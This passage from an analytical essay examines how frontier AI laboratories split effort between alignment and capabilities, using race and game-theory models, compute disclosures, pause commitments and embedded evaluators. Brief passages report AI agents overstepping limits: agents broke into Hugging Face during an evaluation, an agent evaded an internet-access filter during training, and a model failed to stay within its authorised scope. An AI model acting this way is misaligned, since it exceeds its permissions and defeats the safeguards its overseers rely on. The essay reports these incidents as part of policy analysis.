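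OpenAI later broke up several other teams, including one that studied the company's readiness for AGI. Early in 2026 it disbanded a mission alignment team of seven people, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In July it merged safety back into research, and its head of safety left, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. In August it dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

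Closing a team doesn't necessarily reduce the work. CTech reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the August change would create "deeper integration" between safety and model development. He may be right that safety researchers have more influence when they sit with the people who build the models. But a separate team has a budget that outsiders can ask about and a leader who can complain when it shrinks. Once the work is spread across the company, it is much harder to tell whether alignment is getting a smaller share of the company's effort.

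David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said the leading companies weren't being nearly careful enough. He thought specific rules and new laws wouldn't be enough without a change of culture. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, in the newsletter thezvi, reported his departure and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the same week.

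### How Anthropic divides its compute

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that companies report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, while research driven by AI used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

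Anthropic measured the 6% itself, over a single week. The figure isn't comparable with the 1–2% reported for OpenAI, which was one team's share of all the company's compute, including compute used to serve customers. Anthropic's figure covers all its safety work, as a share of research and development alone. Alignment's share may be less than 6%, depending on how much goes to other kinds of safety work.

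Still, 6% is close to the 5% in the reply to the 2025 critic, and it comes from a company that many people consider unusually serious about safety. A steady share would give safety researchers a lot more compute over time, but the gap between compute for safety and compute for everything else would grow just as fast. You found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

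The figures don't show how Anthropic splits its AI labour between alignment and capabilities, which would be the most direct test of the critic's prediction. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measurements like these. It also expects its figures to change if companies coordinate to slow down, which suggests the current split partly reflects what its rivals are doing.

### The pauses of 2026

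Companies slowed some of their own work for safety in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

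In September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

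In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also pointed to the delayed release of its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, from the newsletter thezvi, agreed that decisions like these had been expensive. It also listed a critic's counterevidence, including deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable.

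These decisions are evidence against the view that companies will never give up capabilities progress for safety. Delaying a flagship model costs revenue, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. But most of the pauses followed visible failures that could have led to lawsuits or lost customers, so we would expect them even from a company that responds only to visible misalignment. The pauses provide much less evidence about what a company would do if a model behaved well in every test but a few researchers were still worried.

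OpenAI also announced its August pause within days of news that it was dissolving its Preparedness team. Whatever the merits of that reorganisation, a company can slow training while weakening the position of its safety staff.

### What a pause does for alignment

A pause slows capabilities, but it doesn't by itself move anyone to alignment research. If the whole field stopped capabilities research for a year, the result at the earlier rates would depend on what everyone did during that year.

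| During the year | Danger arrives after | Alignment at that point |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 5 years | 25 |
| Alignment research stops too | 6 years | 25 |
| Alignment research continues as before | 6 years | 30 |
| Capabilities researchers switch to alignment, at a tenth of their usual productivity | 6 years | 32 |
| Capabilities researchers switch and are fully productive | 6 years | 50 |

A two-week pause by the whole field would add about 0.2 points if alignment research continued, and a pause by one company would add less, perhaps nothing. OpenAI said its September pause covered evaluation as well as training, so it may also have stopped alignment experiments that needed the most capable models. The pause may still have been right, since its immediate purpose was to keep agents from doing more damage.

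A company can also slow capabilities research and use the spare chips for something other than alignment. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) includes a sample disclosure, with made-up figures, in which capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. A company that has to pay for its chips would have an obvious reason to do something similar.

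A company can also give alignment more compute without slowing capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. Taking compute from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. Taking it from customers leaves those dates unchanged but still allows more safety research. In Gan's main scenario, taking compute from customers and using it early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best policy tested that also cuts capabilities research.

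The exact numbers depend on assumptions about how much a given amount of compute improves safety, which nobody has measured. They also hold only if the company actually uses the compute for safety. A laboratory that took Gan's advice would have to serve its customers worse to fund work most of them would never notice, and keep doing so in every quarterly budget.

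## How rivals change the effect of one laboratory's choice

A laboratory that protected alignment in every budget would still have rivals that didn't. According to the competition objection, a laboratory that moves effort from capabilities to alignment falls behind, so a less careful one becomes more likely to build dangerous AI first. If the outcome depends on how well that first system is aligned, the move could make a disaster more likely even while making the careful laboratory's own AI safer.

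Suppose a careful laboratory has a 60% chance of arriving before its rival. Its system has a 90% chance of being safe, and the rival's has a 50% chance. The overall chance of a safe outcome is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%. The laboratory then moves effort to alignment, which raises its own system's chance of being safe to 95% but cuts its chance of arriving first to 40%. The overall chance of a safe outcome falls to 68%.

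But if the rival learns enough from the extra alignment work to raise its own figure from 50% to 60%, the overall chance returns to 74%. The objection is therefore strongest when the laboratory loses a lot of ground to much less careful rivals who ignore its results.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful *n* teams would be if each wanted to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

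A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that differences in capability matter more than anything a team can gain by taking fewer safety precautions.

In the simplest case, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are then in the same position, so we can look for a safety level that no team wants to depart from while the others keep to it. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

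- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ.
- It already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now less safe by ε. This costs it ε/*n*.

The gain and the loss are equal when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*ne*). Safety can't exceed 1, so the equilibrium level is min(1, μ/(*ne*)), which matches the paper's formula. When μ and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe.

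Armstrong and colleagues also found that information could increase the danger. At the same settings, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When every team's capability is public, a leading team with a rival close behind reduces its precautions to stay ahead.

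*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) later changed part of this result by modelling two states and allowing for luck, so that the better performer doesn't always win. If a small lead almost guarantees victory and enmity is high, public information is still more dangerous than private information. If luck matters more, public information is safer, because rivals who learn they are far apart in capability compete less. Knowing nothing is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

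The missile race of the late 1950s illustrates the danger of private information. The United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and hurried to build long-range missiles. When it learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 of them and the Soviet Union had 4. A laboratory therefore can't assume that either secrecy or openness about its progress will keep its rivals calm.

Under the 2013 assumptions, the effect of a lone choice also depends heavily on whether rivals know about it. Suppose there are two teams, μ and *e* equal 1, and one team takes full precautions. If the other team doesn't know and keeps its safety level at 0.5, the careful team wins only one time in eight, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%. If the other team knows, and is sure the careful team won't change its mind, its own best safety level rises to about 0.82, because it no longer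 has to compete with a team that cuts corners. The chance of disaster then falls to 12%, and the careful team's expected payoff is also higher, at 0.33 instead of 0.25. But this works only if the rival believes the commitment, and OpenAI's 20% pledge gives rivals a reason to be sceptical.

In the race model, precautions protect only the AI of the team that takes them. Alignment research can also make a rival's AI safer if the rival uses the results. The model therefore describes a laboratory's extra testing of its own products better than it describes publishing an alignment technique.

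### Two games that look alike

People often describe competition between AI developers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes AI this way, with everyone accelerating even though everyone would benefit from joint restraint. In an assurance game, by contrast, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, and races only if it thinks the other probably will.

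The table gives one laboratory's payoffs in an assurance game with a single rival, whose payoffs are the mirror image.

| This laboratory | Rival favours alignment | Rival favours capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Favours alignment | 4 | 0 |
| Favours capabilities | 3 | 2 |

If the rival favours alignment with probability *p*, favouring alignment is worth 4*p* on average. Favouring capabilities is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Favouring alignment is therefore the better choice when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, or when *p* is greater than 2/3. A laboratory that thinks its rival is 60% likely to favour alignment will favour capabilities, although it would prefer that both favour alignment.

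Changing the 3 to a 5 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. The laboratory then does better by favouring capabilities even if it is certain that its rival won't, so reassurance about the rival no longer helps.

More rivals make assurance harder. Suppose a laboratory has four rivals and gets a payoff of 4 for favouring alignment only if all of them do the same. If the rivals decide independently, each has to be about 90% likely to favour alignment for the chance that all four do to exceed 2/3.

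### Which game laboratories are playing

Whether racing serves a laboratory's interests depends on how much it expects to gain by racing against careful rivals, and on how much of the danger it would bear itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe cancels out of the decision because it would hit both sides, so the fear of being beaten becomes the deciding factor. That is right if a catastrophe is equally likely whether or not a particular laboratory races, but not if its racing makes a catastrophe more likely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments that can either pause or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. It allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of a safe win, so self-interest can favour a pause.

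Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that the level of risk decides which kind of game two competing firms are in. Each firm can change its speed at any time. Safety, which could mean the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. There are three possibilities:

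- At low risk, the firms race. They make more money if both race than if both keep pace with safety, so from their own point of view there is no dilemma. The public may disagree, because the firms count only their own profits.
- At intermediate risk, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable. Both firms prefer the slower outcome, but neither can bring it about alone, as in an assurance game.
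- At high risk, racing forever is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

A leader that slows down alone can lose little profit. In one intermediate example, a leader that slows down while its rival always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. That is about 1.5% less, but a firm that cares only about profit will still race.

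Even severe danger may not restrain rivals. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers a case in which risk persists after development stops. In that case, whether rivals hold back depends on how fast the risk grows as they advance. If the risk is already severe and further development doesn't increase it, they have little to lose by continuing.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Three laboratories choose how much of their compute to spend on capabilities research, and arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. Each laboratory gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger it adds. If all three agreed to the pace that was best for them jointly, each would gain by breaking the agreement.

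The models disagree partly because they differ on whether laboratories can react to one another. Gan's laboratories each choose one research share for the whole period, so none can respond to a rival that speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, which gives each a reason not to speed up, since doing so could start a race. Secrecy therefore does more harm in their model than in the 2013 race model, because a firm that can hide its best systems for long enough can build a large lead before its rival responds.

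What companies say is weak evidence about which game they are in. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities to give safety research time to catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. Companies in an assurance game might say this to reassure one another, but a laboratory that plans to race might say it too, because it benefits if its rival slows down. Its payoff rises from 2 to 3 in the table above, and from 2 to 5 in the prisoner's dilemma.

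In a debate in December 2022, one alignment researcher predicted that companies would put 5–50% of total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. The other participant expected 1–5% and doubted that most of the money would produce useful research. A laboratory that believed the second forecast would have had little reason to count on its rivals to fund useful alignment research.

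### When one mistaken laboratory is enough

Even laboratories that are not trying to beat one another can take a risky step too soon. If each can act on its own judgment, the most optimistic laboratory decides whether the step is taken. This is called the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose five laboratories consider a training method that is too dangerous to use, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one uses it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The chance is lower if they all rely on the same evidence, because they tend to be right or wrong together. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar point about responsible developers, who are likely to disagree about what is safe.

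The curse limits what a careful laboratory can achieve by refusing to take a step, since its refusal doesn't stop the other four. Unlike the problems in both games, the curse would remain even with better incentives, because a laboratory that wrongly believes its system is safe may think it is already favouring alignment. The critic of OpenAI's six steps added that fear of other laboratories' mistakes can encourage racing, as each laboratory decides it should get there before a less careful one does.

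### When a lone choice still helps

One laboratory's choice can still help. Suppose five laboratories each add 1 point to alignment and 4 points to capabilities a year, and AI becomes dangerous when capabilities reach 100 points. Together they add 5 points to alignment and 20 to capabilities a year, the same illustrative rates as before. If one laboratory then moves half of its capabilities effort to alignment, where the effort is just as productive, the outcome depends on how its rivals respond.

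| Response | Capabilities per year | Usable alignment per year | Danger arrives after | Alignment at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes anything | 20 | 5 | 5 years | 25 |
| One laboratory moves effort and rivals carry on | 18 | 7 | 5.6 years | 38.9 |
| Rivals make up the lost capabilities with new resources | 20 | 7 | 5 years | 35 |
| Rivals make them up by cutting their own alignment work | 20 | 5 | 5 years | 25 |
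| Rivals make them up with new resources and ignore the laboratory's results | 20 | 4 | 5 years | 20 |

If a laboratory shifts from capabilities to alignment research and its rivals carry on as before, it adds alignment work and gives other alignment researchers more time. If the rivals restore the old pace by hiring its former capabilities staff or winning its customers, the extra time disappears but the extra alignment work remains, so the choice still helps. That benefit disappears too if the rivals catch up by moving their own alignment researchers to capabilities work.

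In the last row, the four rivals have 20 points of alignment available instead of 25 because they have stopped using the laboratory's work, including the 1 point a year they used before. They might stop because the laboratory has fallen behind and its findings no longer seem relevant to their models. If they had never used its work, they would have had 20 points in either case, and the choice would have made no difference to them.

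If the rivals make up the lost capabilities and use a fraction *u* of the laboratory's alignment results, they end up with 20 + 15*u* points. This exceeds the original 25 if they use more than a third of the results.

The example generously assumes that effort is equally productive in both fields. If the reassigned researchers were only a tenth as productive at alignment, alignment would reach 28.9 with rivals carrying on and 26 with rivals making up the loss. Both figures are still above 25, but the gain in the second case could easily disappear if the rivals ignored even a few of the results.

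The example also assumes that every laboratory's capabilities research brings danger closer, for instance because laboratories learn from one another. If danger depends only on the fastest laboratory, as in Fudenberg and Koh, slowing down gains time only if the leading laboratory does it. A laboratory further back can still help by producing alignment results that the leader uses.

Gan gives a less favourable estimate of what one laboratory can achieve by slowing down. In the main scenario, three laboratories each spend half their compute on capabilities research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one of them cuts its share almost to zero, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three cut their shares almost to zero, it would fall to 6%, so one laboratory acting alone achieves about 27% of the reduction that all three could achieve together.

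Gan chose these inputs for illustration, and rivals could respond in either direction. When one of the three laboratories slows down slightly, the others slow down too if the commercial prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory would be worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less. The laboratory that slows down also gives its spare compute to customers, and its rivals don't learn from its safety research. The 27% is therefore an estimate of the effect of restraint alone, without the extra alignment results that account for most of the gain in the five-laboratory example.

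### Whether rivals use shared results

The spread of RLHF suggests that rivals are most likely to adopt alignment techniques that make their products better. A laboratory that wants its work to help other laboratories therefore has to consider the alignment tax its techniques would impose on them. It also has to keep access to models similar enough to theirs for its results to carry over, which is a reason not to fall too far behind.

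*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing is also likely to encourage secrecy and make it harder for rivals, presumably the United States and China, to cooperate on essential safety research. Even if a laboratory published all its alignment findings, a competitor might not be able to use them without details of the model they were tested on. Publishing those details could also give away capabilities.

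Adoption can also lead rivals to take more risks. Gan tested what happens if safety research becomes 25% more productive. With the pace of development unchanged, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories respond to the lower danger by raising capabilities research from 50% to 61% of their compute, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across all the cases where safety research improved, faster racing cancelled 26–34% of the benefit.

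That is a substantial loss, but most of the benefit remains. In the five-laboratory example, with rivals using all the results, alignment would fall back to 25 only if the field's capabilities research sped up from 20 to 28 points a year. Each of the four rivals would have to go from 4 points a year to 6.5. They could speed up that much if alignment was the main thing holding them back, but ordinary competition for one laboratory's lost customers seems unlikely to make them do so.

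### A research system that customers never use

Leike answered the competition objection by arguing that an automated alignment researcher, unlike a chatbot, doesn't have to compete for customers, so a laboratory can accept a higher alignment tax on it. His example, in an interview with AXRP, was the plan to give the system small, self-contained tasks. Training it on human feedback about each step, instead of rewarding it for the final result, might make it less capable, but the alternative is to hire more people, whose numbers can't grow nearly as fast.

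This is a good answer to the worry that nobody would buy such a system, but the laboratory still faces competition, because its rivals affect how long the system has to work. Suppose the system could add 10 points to alignment a year without the tax and 6 with it. With the tax, it would produce 30 points over five years instead of 50. If rivals bring danger forward by a year, it has only four years and produces 24. The tax may still be worth accepting, because 24 points that people can trust are better than the 40 untrustworthy points the system would produce in those four years without it.

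The laboratory also has to pay for the system with income from its products that do compete. A rival that uses the same number of chips for products can use the revenue to buy more chips.

The alignment tax may also return after the research is done. If the automated researcher finds a way to align more capable systems, someone still has to apply it to the systems that companies sell. A method that makes those systems much less useful will face the same resistance as any other technique with a high alignment tax. Leike's reply therefore shows how a laboratory could do the research despite competition, but rivals would still need a reason to use the results.

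### Spending a lead on alignment

A laboratory that is ahead can slow down for a while without being overtaken. In 2023 one researcher estimated how much alignment work a leader could do in that time. In the researcher's scenario, a cautious group of developers keeps its lead until going further would create a serious risk of AI taking over. It then stops capabilities research and uses its AI for alignment until its rivals catch up.

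The estimate starts with a language model trained for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips as of early 2023. Running copies of the model on the same chips would produce about 20 million tokens (pieces of words) a second. The researcher assumed that 100 tokens would achieve as much as a human researcher does in one second. On that basis, each month of lead would be worth 15,000 people working for 15 months. These assumptions should give about 40,000 people, because the published calculation includes the machines' longer working hours when working out their speed but not when working out their number.

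Either figure would be enormous for a field that had about 300 full-time researchers in 2022. But the researcher admitted to more or less making up the figure of 100 tokens. If the true number were 1,000, the same lead would produce a tenth as much work. People might also be unable to check the output quickly enough, and then more copies would achieve little. And if a rival stole the model, the group would lose its entire lead at once.

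The plan also requires the group to advance capabilities as fast as its competitors until it stops, which conflicts with moving effort to alignment early. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI advances twice as fast, each generation of models is available for safety research for only half as long before a more capable one replaces it. Less safety research will then be complete by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. A laboratory that speeds up the whole field to gain a few months' lead for its own alignment research reduces the time everybody has for such research.

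A laboratory with a lead doesn't face that problem, but it may be reluctant to give up its lead. In Gan's main scenario, a laboratory one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize. Spending the whole year on alignment would reduce its chance to one in three. Fudenberg and Koh found that a leader may pause and let its rival catch up if safety isn't too far behind. If safety is far behind, waiting for it takes too long, so the leader keeps racing. A profit-seeking laboratory may therefore be least willing to spend its lead when alignment most needs the time.

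Letting a rival catch up also has risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competition between states, finds that a moderately hostile or not very capable laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A pause could remove that restraint by giving the laggard time to catch up. Once it does, it will have a system as capable as the one the leader judged too dangerous to develop further, and the leader's months of alignment research will make that system safer only if the rival uses the results.

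## What could bind several laboratories to the choice

A leading laboratory would lose less by pausing if its rivals had to pause too. An agreement or a law could limit the pace of every laboratory's capabilities research, and it could also set the share of effort each one gives to alignment. Most calls for coordination concern pace, but the two measures have different effects.

In the simple model, alignment at the moment of danger depends only on the ratio between the two rates of progress. The table starts from the same illustrative rates as before.

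| What the agreement does | Alignment per year | Capabilities per year | Danger arrives after | Alignment at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 20 | 5 years | 25 |
| Halves all AI research | 2.5 | 10 | 10 years | 25 |
| Halves capabilities research only | 5 | 10 | 10 years | 50 |
| Doubles alignment research only | 10 | 20 | 5 years | 50 |

Slowing all research gives governments five more years to prepare but leaves alignment at 25. Doubling alignment research raises alignment to 50 but gives governments no extra time. Slowing only capabilities research does both, but someone has to decide which research counts as capabilities.

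### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, committed Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the safety procedures. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

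Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. If Anthropic lacked a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promised to pause. It would instead publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk, with some outside review. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, still had an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An employee defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. But the employee accepted that people had easily got the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic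 was responsible for that.

One critic, replying to the same post, said that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding more than a dozen times and had told the critic to hold the company to it. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in his newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. He asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

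Anthropic reasonably argues that one company's pause achieves much less than a joint one. But a promise to pause matters most when competition is close, because a company with a large lead can pause without falling behind, even if it never promised to. If every laboratory adopted the new rule and none had a significant lead, nobody would have to pause. This is close to the actual situation, since Dario Amodei has said that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

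The change also makes other promises less believable. In the assurance game, a laboratory holds back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too, and it will have less confidence in a rival that has already dropped one promise to pause.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A conditional commitment is a promise to do something if named others do the same. It differs from Anthropic's new rule because it depends on how rivals behave instead of how far behind they are. A laboratory that makes one doesn't risk holding back alone, which is the outcome it fears most in an assurance game.

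A laboratory that promises to hold back if its rivals do has to specify which rivals must take part. Suppose it has four rivals, and each is 90% likely to take part. If the laboratory insists on all four, its commitment takes effect about 66% of the time. If it accepts any three, the chance rises to about 95%, but the laboratory may have to hold back while one rival races. That could be reckless if the rival is in the lead, though acceptable if it is far behind.

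An agreement to slow down needs a trigger, such as a starting date or a model passing a particular test. If two laboratories each promise to slow down once the other does, both can keep their promises without ever slowing down. Lawfare, a legal publication, quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

Finally, the laboratories have to be able to check on one another. Suppose the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma are yearly: two careful laboratories get 4 each, a laboratory that races against a careful one gets 5, and two that race get 2 each. Suppose also that danger is three years away, and that a laboratory starts racing once it discovers that its rival is cheating.

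A laboratory that keeps its promise for all three years gets 12. One that cheats undetected for all three gets 15, but if its rival finds out after a year, it gets 5 + 2 + 2, or 9. If the cheating stays hidden for two years, the laboratory gets 12, the same as if it had kept its promise. Quick detection can therefore sustain an agreement even when each laboratory would rather race. But the agreement gets weaker towards the end, because a rival that needs a year to notice cheating can't respond to any that begins in the final year.

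### The letter and the essay

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the laboratories wanted some way to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

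According to Fortune (2026), employees of frontier laboratories wrote in an open letter that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of AI progress across the whole frontier. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorsed the request and stressed that it was for mechanisms for later use, not for a slowdown now. The request concerned only the pace of automated AI development, so a laboratory could support it fully without moving anyone to alignment.

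On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
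2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the others. He had opposed a slowdown in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time, but he now thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if people used them to advance alignment. The plan therefore relies on companies spending the extra time on alignment, but all three of its steps are meant to check companies or slow them down.

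Sam Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, but that research itself was unlikely to slow. Holding back a release may prevent misuse, but it doesn't delay the danger from models that a company uses internally. It could even speed up capabilities research if the company gives researchers the chips it would have needed to serve customers. So two executives can support "pacing" and still disagree about whether anyone has to slow down.

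### What happened to the pledge on evaluators

Embedded evaluators could provide the checking that a conditional commitment needs, though they don't directly change the pace or the share. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as expecting voluntary standards between companies to work better with evaluators permanently in place.

Anthropic acted first, and by 15 October it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public, but it can't veto METR's findings.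 Other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether its models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

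These terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons and choose which employees Apollo's team speaks to. Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI, but others reached similar conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme much more restrictive than the pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise. He hoped the pilot would lead to something stronger.

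In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains that one company can adopt a good practice and put pressure on others to copy it, partly because job applicants notice. He calls this a "race to the top", and there is fairly good evidence for it. Anthropic promised to give outsiders "employee-like access", OpenAI matched the promise within a day, and both had outsiders at work or under contract about two months later. But nobody had defined the term beforehand, so each company could decide what it meant.

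The assessors at OpenAI are studying how its models behave and how good its tests and safeguards are, so outsiders will learn little from them about how it divides its research. Anthropic's plan to let evaluators monitor its measurements of compute and AI labour would be more useful, because an outsider could then report whether alignment's share was falling. Nobody could easily do that when OpenAI's superalignment team was asking for its 20% of compute.

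### A waiting period with an exemption for safety

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed American legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and the power to block models that lack adequate safeguards. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

Anthropic also took several steps by itself. It postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. The delay slows development, and the transfer raises the share of staff working on alignment, though some of those employees will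 protect computer systems instead.

For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff can't use the model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

Suppose a new model arrives every 180 days and makes research 50% faster than the previous one. If both fields use each model immediately, alignment still reaches 25. If every laboratory keeps its capabilities teams on the old model for 14 days while safety teams switch immediately, alignment reaches about 25.7. A 60-day wait raises this to about 28, and a 90-day wait to 30. Anthropic's own rule is therefore more useful as a trial than as protection, though a longer wait that applied to every laboratory could help much more.

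A company could get around the rule by training its models in smaller steps and arguing that no single step advances the frontier. It could also describe capabilities research as safety work to get early access to the new model.

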